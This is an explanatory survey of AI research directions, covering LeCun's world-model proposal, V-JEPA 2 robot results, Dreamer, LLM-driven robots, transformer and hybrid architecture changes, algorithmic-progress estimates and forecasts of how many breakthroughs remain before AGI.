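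*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3.5-27B edited its own weights directly. The model had access to its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs, but could not use gradient descent. In eight sessions, it submitted an edit three times and withdrew its edit five times. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Two smaller models from the same family made random changes that ruined them, and the smallest made no edit.

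The model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten part of one layer with noise. It found the damaged part by looking for abnormally large weights, then capped those weights. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

The model diagnosed and fixed a fault in its own network, which is remarkable, but it did not learn any new mathematics by doing so. Its most successful edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Continual learning would also require each edit to build on the last, but every session started from the original weights.

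## LeCun's proposal: planning with a learned model of the world

Yann LeCun agrees with Sutton that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he wants agents to learn mainly by watching rather than by acting, as Sutton proposes. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems were still far less reliable than people after millions of simulated trials. He thinks this is because the teenager already has a world model. Someone who knows how heavy objects move can predict that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, without having to try it.

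### The case against tokens and rewards

LeCun's main objection to language models is that their way of handling uncertainty doesn't extend to video. A language model can give a probability to every token that might come next, because its vocabulary is a finite list. Nobody can make such a list for video, because even a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, or about 18 billion billion.

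A network can output a single predicted image instead, but then it tends to average the possibilities. Suppose a car is equally likely to turn left or right at a fork, and a pixel on the left road will be 1 if the car goes left and 0 if it goes right. Predicting 0.5 for that pixel gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0 or 1 gives 0.5. Training therefore favors a faint image of the car on both roads.

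LeCun also argues that much of common sense appears in no text, because people learn it from contact with the physical world. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 study that fits this view. A language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had no usable map of the city. LeCun also wrote in 2022 that it was essentially impossible to give such models a goal while they were running, but users of coding agents now do this routinely.

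LeCun objects to reinforcement learning because a reward contains very little information. Each screen DQN saw had 7,056 pixels, but the reward that came with it was a single number, usually 0. A system that learns to predict what it will see next has far more to learn from, and it can learn without taking expensive or dangerous actions. LeCun therefore gives reward a minor role and openly disagrees with "Reward is enough".

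### The parts of the agent

The proposed agent has a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world, and a world model, which predicts how that state will change if the agent takes certain actions. A cost module scores each predicted state, and lower scores are better. An actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs.

The cost module has two parts. Engineers set the first, the intrinsic cost, which covers conditions such as a low battery or a dangerous temperature. It can also include drives such as curiosity. Training never changes it, because an agent that could alter its own basic drives might drift toward bad behavior. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, much as the pole balancer's critic predicted failure.

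To decide what to do, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor revises the sequence until the total is low, carries out only the first action or two, and then plans again from what it observes. Planning this way is slow, so LeCun also wants the agent to train a fast policy to copy the planner's choices. AlphaGo Zero similarly trained its network on the results of its own search.

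Long plans need several levels of detail. A driver can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds and its arrival time to within several minutes, but not its exact path for the whole journey. LeCun proposes stacking world models so that the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Sutton's options have a similar aim, but his model predicts the results of behaviors the agent has practiced, while LeCun's would learn mostly from observation.

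Another module, the configurator, is supposed to break a task into subgoals and set up the other modules for each one. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to do this. This is a large gap, because much of the difficulty of a long task is in choosing good subgoals.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun's method for training the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It hides part of a video and trains a network to predict a summary of the hidden part, where the summary is a list of numbers that another network computes. In simplified form, the loss is:

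L = | P(E(x)) − E(y) |

Here x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, E is the encoder that produces the summaries, and P is the predictor. If the video shows a car passing some trees, the summary can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the movement of each leaf, which nobody could predict.

If the encoder outputs 0 for every video, the predictor can output 0 too, and the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing. This failure is called collapse. One remedy, VICReg, compares the summaries of many clips. It adds a penalty if any number in the summary hardly varies from clip to clip, and another if two numbers always vary together, since the second would then add no information.

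V-JEPA 2, the best-documented JEPA for video, uses a different remedy. It computes the target E(y) with a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights. Gradient descent treats that target as fixed, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by moving the target toward a constant. DQN's target network worked in a similar way.

A summary alone doesn't determine which way the car will turn at the fork. LeCun's design gives the predictor an extra input, for example 0 for left and 1 for right, so that it can make one definite prediction for each case. This input must carry little information, because otherwise it could contain the answer and the predictor would learn to copy it.

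### Planning by minimizing a cost

Suppose a robot has to push a box 10 centimeters, and its world model predicts that a push of strength a moves the box 2a centimeters. The cost is the squared distance from the goal, (2a − 10)². The robot first considers a push of 1, which has a predicted cost of 64. The slope of the cost there is −32, so the robot raises a by one tenth of 32, to 4.2, and the predicted cost falls to 2.56. The next step raises a to 4.84. The robot makes these calculations before it touches the box, and further steps bring a closer to the correct value, 5.

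An agent that learns a policy from reward has no such formula, so it has to try many real pushes. If the goal changes to 6 centimeters, the planner can use the same model to find a push of 3. The policy needs more training unless its earlier training already included different goals.

The planner depends on an accurate model. If the floor is sticky and the box moves only 1.5a centimeters, a push of 5 leaves it 2.5 centimeters short, and the robot has to look and plan again. Small errors like this are easy to correct, but they accumulate when the model predicts many steps in a row.

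### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this design at Meta, where LeCun then worked. The researchers trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures but had no labels showing which attempts had succeeded, and the system used no reward at any stage.

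The user gives the program a picture of the goal. The program tries 800 random movements in the world model, keeps those whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the goal picture, and generates new movements similar to them. After ten rounds it carries out the best movement, which can be up to about 13 centimeters long, and starts again.

Assran and colleagues ran the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitation and had trained on over a million recorded robot attempts. The success rates are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each:

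| Task | Octo (%) | V-JEPA 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

The individual numbers are rough because there were so few trials. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, which makes little sense unless chance or the extra goal pictures helped. But its lead over Octo on most tasks is too large to be due to chance.

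A second comparison, with Nvidia's video-generating model Cosmos, bears on whether to predict pixels. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. Cosmos never succeeded at picking up and placing an object, though it might have done better with an equally thorough search. The difference in speed supports LeCun's claim that predicting summaries takes less computation than predicting pixels.

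The experiment tested much less than the 2022 design. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one movement ahead. For picking up and placing, people did the configurator's job by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. A full attempt has 18 movements, so moving a cup takes almost five minutes of computing.

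### JEPA since 2025

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion in its first three months, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun said in March that its first models would come "quickly", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In September AMI's vice president Michael Rabbat, who helped lead the V-JEPA 2 project, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

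The evidence from 2026 is therefore mostly research papers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle that give theoretical support for predicting summaries but also find current models brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero argued in October that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, it is good evidence about efficiency, but an agent also has to use its picture of the world to act.

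A model can predict the next few steps well and still plan poorly for distant goals. In a hobby project, *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt a small JEPA from another 2026 paper and trained it on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines, and planning with it brought Mario to within two and five pixels of nearby goals. When the goal was distant, Mario could not reliably get over the first major obstacle.

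A likely reason is that the difference between the present picture and the goal picture is a poor measure of progress over long distances, because getting past an obstacle may not make the two look any more alike. The agent needs an estimate of how far it still has to go, which the critic provides in LeCun's design. The critic is essentially a value function, so this part of reinforcement learning seems hard to do without.

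### Practice inside a learned simulator

Danijar Hafner and colleagues take a rival approach in a series of programs called Dreamer, which also learn a world model but use it for practice. The program starts from a recorded situation, predicts what would follow from its own actions, and trains an actor and a critic on the predicted rewards. The trained actor then chooses actions immediately, without V-JEPA 2's 16 seconds of search.

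In 2022 a robot dog using this method learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, from scratch and without a hand-built simulator. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always need millions of real-world trials. It supports LeCun's view that an agent with a world model needs less experience, but counts against his view that reward should play only a small part.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to play Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It found a diamond, which takes a long chain of steps, in 0.7% of hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step in the chain, in 29%. Because the policy trains inside a learned model of the game, it can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as it could with any simulator.

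Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates the simulator itself. From a text description, it produces a scene that a person or an agent can move around in for a few minutes at a time, at 24 frames per second. It predicts every pixel, which LeCun considers wasteful. It avoids blurring all the possible futures together by generating one plausible future. That is good enough for an agent to practice in, but a robot about to lift a full glass needs an accurate prediction of what will happen.

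### Language models in control of robots

If LeCun is right about tokens, language models should be bad at controlling robots, and for years they were. As late as August 2026, 蒋's article gave folding clothes as an example of their weakness.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practices each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

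Astra has also improved on real robots, where objects behave less predictably than in simulation. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test in which the robotics company XDOF used two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Various models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt task.

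Specialized robot models no longer lead, either. Language models rank first and second on an index of robot tests in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground also finds that robots are still slow, that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and that the smartest systems cost the most to run.

These results refute the strong form of LeCun's claim, that systems built on language models cannot handle continuous, noisy data. They don't show which part of Astra's undisclosed training made the difference. Astra takes in images as well as text and may have learned a world model during training, in which case LeCun would be right that an agent needs one but wrong about how to build it. His argument about efficiency still holds, because a child learns to handle a cup without first learning from huge amounts of text.

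Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At one part a minute, that would still mean two or three failures an hour. The trial shows that such models can do useful physical work, but a production line presents the same few parts in the same place, so it doesn't show how the models would cope with an unfamiliar setting.

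### Driverless cars

LeCun's statement that machines are far from human reliability at driving, his own example, is out of date where Waymo operates. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The remaining failures are closer to what LeCun described. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Most human drivers have never encountered a rolling police roadblock either, but they can work out what the officers want.

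A JEPA might not have stopped behind the patrol cars. Understanding a roadblock depends more on understanding people's intentions than on the physics of moving objects, and none of the JEPA experiments tested whether a model could understand intentions. Waymo's engineers also have a learned model of the world. In February 2026 the company announced a driving simulator, built on Genie 3, that generates rare events for its software to practice on. Such a simulator can help only with events that someone thinks to ask for or that it happens to produce.

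## What changed from one system to the next

The main systems from 1983 to 2026 compare as follows. OaK is missing because nobody has built it.

| System | Source of reward | Starting knowledge | Network | Search or memory | What was new | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancer (1983) | −1 when the pole fell | 162 hand-made boxes | One weight per box in each of two units | Fading traces of recent boxes | A critic that gave feedback at every step | Anything except balance a pole |
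| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | Result of the game | Rules, later expert features | One hidden layer | Short look-ahead | Expert-level play learned mostly by self-play | Carry its success over to chess or Go |
| DQN (2013–2015) | Changes in the game score | None | Convolutional | Replay store, in training only | Learning from pixels | Play a second game with the same weights |
| AlphaGo (2015–2016) | Win or loss | 30 million positions from human games | Convolutional | Tree search | Learned networks that guided a search | Learn without human games |
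| AlphaZero (2017) | Win, draw or loss | Rules | Convolutional, with residual connections | Tree search, also in training | One method for three games | Plan without exact rules |
| MuZero (2019) | Score or result | None, apart from legal moves | Convolutional, with a learned world model | Tree search inside the model | Planning without the rules | Score in Montezuma's Revenge |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Model of human preferences | GPT-3 | Transformer | Text in the context | Following varied instructions | Withstand long training on its reward |
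| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Mostly answer checks | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Transformer | Chain of thought | A published recipe for learning to reason | Solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | None | A million hours of video | Encoder and predictor | Search over predicted results | Robot planning from predicted summaries | Choose its own subgoals |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Correct, short, well-written code | Kimi K2.5 and more code | Transformer | Tools and its own summaries | Learning what to keep in its summaries | Solve over a third of CursorBench |
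| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Notes and stored reasoning | Near-perfect play of unfamiliar games | Complete most freelance projects |

Few of these innovations are network architectures in the narrow sense, and reinforcement learning researchers borrowed most of those architectures from other fields. Convolutional layers and residual connections came from image recognition, and the transformer came from machine translation. MuZero and V-JEPA 2 are partial exceptions because each has a network that predicts the results of actions.

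The main learning rules, including temporal-difference learning, Q-learning, policy gradients and training on the results of a search, date from before 2020. GRPO, from 2024, is a simpler form of PPO. Since 2022, more of the novelty has been in the source of reward, which now includes human ratings, checked answers and software tests. Memory and search outside the network have also changed. AlphaGo searched a tree of moves, while a language model relies mostly on text it writes for itself. Scale has grown throughout, and the largest open models are now pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

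### The common core and the break in 2022

Every system in the table with a published reward compared its results with an expected result, but the systems calculated the expected result differently. The pole balancer used its critic's prediction, while DeepSeek-R1 used the average reward of several answers to the same question.

The systems differ far more in where their knowledge comes from. TD-Gammon, DQN and AlphaZero started with random weights and learned to play almost entirely from reward. InstructGPT and its successors started with networks already trained on a large part of the internet. For both InstructGPT and R1, reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of the computing that pretraining did. That fraction doesn't measure how much of a model's knowledge came from reinforcement learning, and later models may use much more computing for it. But when the reward comes from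 a program that checks mathematics answers, a model can't learn unrelated facts from it, such as French history.

Pretraining also eases the exploration problem. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning began to work on language models.

In Go, AlphaGo Zero improved on AlphaGo by training without human games. Nobody has similarly removed human data from the training of a general language model.

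### The transformer since 2017

The evidence about recent networks comes from open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that is still a transformer, but nearly every part has changed.

The most widespread change is the mixture of experts. In the original design, every token passes through the same small neural network in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then store more knowledge without doing proportionally more arithmetic. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Mixtral 8×7B used 28% of its weights for each token in 2024 (12.9 billion of 46.7 billion). A year later, Kimi K2 used 3% (32.6 billion of about a trillion). DeepSeek-V4's larger version also uses about 3% (49 billion of 1.6 trillion).

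Attention requires a lot of computation in long texts because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons each time the model applies attention, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. The model also has to store a key and a value for every earlier token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce these demands. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. Linear attention and state space models compress the whole text into a fixed-size summary, so each new token takes the same amount of computation, but the model can no longer look up an individual token. Hybrid models combine these methods, usually by using different ones in different layers.

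DeepSeek-V4 merges the stored keys and values of neighboring tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and read only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more and read all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the stored keys and values that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by splitting its 40 layers into two halves and having most of the prompt skip the second half. It uses 8 billion weights per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing.

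These changes mainly affect what a model costs to run. More efficient attention can make a task affordable, but it doesn't teach the model anything. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, too few for a long session with a coding agent. A context of a million tokens can hold hundreds of commands and their results. Tan and colleagues caution that a longer context doesn't guarantee that the model will find what it needs.

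Developers have not settled on one design. Tan and colleagues examined 59 model releases and found that attention mechanisms were becoming more varied. The strongest open models still had some way to look up individual tokens.

### A hybrid and a transformer compared

Hybrids are the best candidates for a change that affects ability as well as cost. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to match Olmo 3, an existing transformer, as closely as possible. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size state S. With only one key to remember, the update would be:

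S ← α(1 − 2β)S + v

Here v is the new value, and the layer calculates α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. If α is close to 1 and β is 0.5, the new value replaces the old one. If α and β are both close to 1 and v is 0, the state changes sign. A layer could therefore track whether a light is on by changing the sign each time the text mentions someone pressing the switch. Transformers have trouble with long chains of such changes, although they can get around this by writing down the state as they go.

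Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of long texts, it scored 85.0 to Olmo 3's 70.9. Part of that lead came from a different method of extending the context. With the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. From smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues project that a transformer needs 1.3 to 1.9 times as many tokens as a hybrid, with the higher figure for models with 70 billion weights.

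After supervised training and DPO, the hybrid still led on MMLU but solved only 10.1% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 23.5% for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues suspect that training data chosen for Olmo 3 suited the hybrid less well. They had not yet trained the hybrid with reinforcement learning, and a setting it needed for numerical stability slowed its text generation, which would make rollouts take longer. The experiment is good evidence that architecture can make pretraining more efficient, but it doesn't show that hybrids make better agents.

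### How much algorithms have contributed

Researchers usually measure an advance by how much computing it saves. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computing, its compute-equivalent gain is 3.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They used a formula for prediction loss in which better algorithms have the same effect as a larger network or more data:

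L = A / (N e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters are constants that Ho and colleagues fitted to the models' results. They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. The transformer accounted for a factor of only about 7, with a range of 3 to 46. Growth in the amount of computing used explained 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

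These estimates are uncertain. The formula treats progress as a steady trend shared by all developers, although some had better methods than others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. Ho and colleagues also warned that some methods might help large models more than small ones.

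Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first replaced components of a small modern transformer, such as its activation function and optimizer, with older or simpler ones. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together with the gain from the transformer itself predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

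They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. By their fitted curves, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computing increases tenfold. Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, this gives:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Better balance of network size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |
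| Total | About 3,360 | 11.7 |

The second row is a change in how to use extra computing. A 2020 recommendation was to use it mainly for larger networks. The 2022 finding known as Chinchilla scaling was that network size and data should grow equally. This change and the transformer together account for 88% of the doublings. Much of the apparently steady progress since 2017 may therefore come from an old invention whose benefits grew as companies spent more on computing.

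The total is much less certain than the ranking. The largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the results for 2023 extrapolate to about 100,000 times as much computing. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25% moves the total from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves stay fixed where Gundlach and colleagues measured them. The same two changes still account for most of the total. But the last row includes a gain of only 2 for mixture of experts, taken from other research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 and 20 at large scale. If those are right, at least one later change to the network mattered much more than it appears to in the table.

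In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of data from that of the network and its training recipe. They combined published recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their comparison starts after the transformer was introduced, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' result. The models were again small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less. They also note that many changes to the network were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment cannot measure.

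Companies' private methods are harder to assess. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computing power, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. But it finds that developers' own techniques can change the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61.

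### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

These efficiency estimates are of little use for judging reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues excluded everything after pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues considered only advances up to 2023. Both measured how well a model predicts text, which reinforcement learning isn't meant to improve.

The benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from, so a better test would not solve the problem. Suppose reinforcement learning raises an old base model's score on a set of problems from 5% to 6%, and the same training raises a new base model's score from 20% to 70%. The total improvement, from 5% to 70%, is 65 points. If the better base model is counted first, it gets 15 of those points and reinforcement learning gets 50, but if reinforcement learning is counted first, it gets 1 point and the better base model gets 64.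 Patel and Han could divide the credit between data and recipes because the effect of each barely depended on the other.

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning with checkable rewards probably produces larger gains at larger scale, but knows of no study that has measured this. The method may help models most with unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. Epoch AI says companies publish too little about the computing they use after pretraining. It cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times as much training computing. Those models also use more computing for every answer.

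It isn't always clear what counts as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. It then trained the final DeepSeek-V4 to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the final model wrote. This last stage was distillation, but the specialists had learned much of what they passed on through reinforcement learning.

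SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison at a leading company, but it would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have learned partly from the outputs of another model, GPT-4.5, which would mean some of the gain came from GPT-4.5's pretraining.

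## Estimates of how many advances remain

Some researchers say that no further advances are needed to reach general intelligence, some say one or two, and some say that the field needs a new foundation. Counting advances that nobody has made yet is even harder than dividing the credit for past progress.

### None, or none that people must make

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang say that AGI has arrived, which implies that no more advances are needed to reach it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, leaned the same way in late 2025. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that he wished everyone could agree that we had already passed AGI and that superintelligence was the next goal.

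Another possibility is that current methods need only more computing power and data. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind analysis, reports a fairly broad consensus that the basic recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and fixed weights won't reach human level.

Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for scaling current methods a long way. The agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical ideal. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and uses the resulting predictions to plan. No computer can run AIXI, but a network trained to predict very varied data approximates the prediction part, and search or reinforcement learning might supply the planning. Genewein and colleagues say this argument is neither complete nor conclusive.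 It also doesn't establish how much data or computing a useful approximation would need.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to do much of the remaining research. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that models good at coding and AI research would help build their successors, so that each generation would arrive sooner. He thought the process could take a few years and found it hard to see how it could take longer, though he acknowledged that AI cannot speed up some steps, such as chip manufacturing. If he is right, the number of missing advances matters much less, because AI could find ten of them almost as easily as two. But this assumes that models good at writing code can also come up with the research ideas. Hassabis, on the same stage, pointed out that code and mathematics are easier to automate because their results can be checked, while testing a chemical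 prediction may require an experiment.

### One or two

The best-known estimate is from Hassabis, who told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs." He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but he leaned toward thinking it would not. He is sure that large pretrained models will be a key component of AGI either way, and he rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

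He has been fairly specific about what is missing:

- **Continual learning.** Hassabis wants use to change the model itself, not just what is in its context. AlphaZero's methods worked for this in games, he says, but may not carry over to the real world.
- **Memory.** *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese summary of two interviews from May, reports that he considers very long contexts a makeshift solution. A million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. The brain keeps what is important and discards the rest.
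- **Long-term planning.** People spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. Hassabis says current systems can't plan on that scale, and he thinks they will need world models to do it.
- **Consistency.** Models perform at the level of a PhD in some areas and make elementary mistakes in others.

His estimates of the number and the date have not moved together:

| Date | Advances still needed | Time to AGI |
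|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A list of missing abilities, without a number | Probably 3–5 years |
| December 2025 | One or two as large as the transformer | 5–10 years |
| January 2026 | Probably one or two | 5–10 years |
| May 2026 | Even odds that one or two are needed | – |
| October 2026 | No number reported | 2–3 years |

The December entry comes from *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of an interview. Hassabis's dates are not entirely consistent, even within one week. At Davos he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, but on stage he stood by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. The latest change is clear, though, as Hassabis said in October that he was "updating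 nearer and nearer." He still expected AGI to differ from current models by thinking consistently and having original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, objects that such lists don't fit with such short forecasts. Researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades; papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning date to the early 1990s. Hassabis also doesn't seem certain his list is complete. Bouchard suggests asking forecasters about each problem separately and suspects most would then give later dates for AGI.

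As a rough calculation, suppose the last two advances of the necessary size were the transformer in 2017 and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024, and that such advances arrive at random, once every seven years on average. The chance of at least one in the next three years is then about 35%, and the chance of at least two is about 7%. Someone certain that AGI needs two more should therefore not expect it by 2029.

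But in May Hassabis gave even odds that no new advance is needed. If the other half is split equally between one and two advances, the chance that every necessary advance arrives within three years is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.07, or about 60%. His forecast is therefore consistent with his uncertainty about the number, provided that scaling alone would produce general intelligence within three years if no advance is needed. The rate in this example is based on only two events, and it could rise as more people and more AI systems work on the problem. The age of a problem is also a poor guide to how long it will last. Programs were bad at recognizing photographs for decades, then improved quickly from 2012.

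Hassabis's estimate is for an AGI that could produce a new theory of physics, invent a genre of art and control a body like an elite athlete. A more primitive general intelligence might need fewer advances.

### A new foundation

Sutton and LeCun think the field needs a different foundation, and neither estimates how many advances remain. Sutton has named two missing methods for his OaK architecture, but that count isn't comparable to Hassabis's, because Hassabis would add the missing breakthroughs to a pretrained language model and Sutton would start without one.

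Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a position between theirs. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research. He did not think a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His main reason was that models generalize far worse than people, who need much less practice to learn a skill reliably. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements but something important would still be missing. He has not publicly said what his company, Safe Superintelligence, thinks is missing.

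Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He objected to calling 2025 the year of agents and preferred "the decade of agents". He said agents still needed continual learning, better handling of images and other kinds of input, and the ability to operate a computer well. He considered these problems difficult but solvable, and expected solving them to take years of ordinary work rather than one decisive discovery.

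### What the surveys asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and about 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

This is good evidence that most of those researchers thought more advances were needed, but it doesn't show how many. Their answers also depended on what they took "current approaches" to include. OpenAI had released o1 only six months before the report came out, and R1 was two months old. Someone who thought of scaling as larger pretraining runs could answer "very unlikely" and still expect much more progress from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

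The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, rather than how many advances that will take. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the answers from April and May. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. Both answers assume that the milestone arrives this century.

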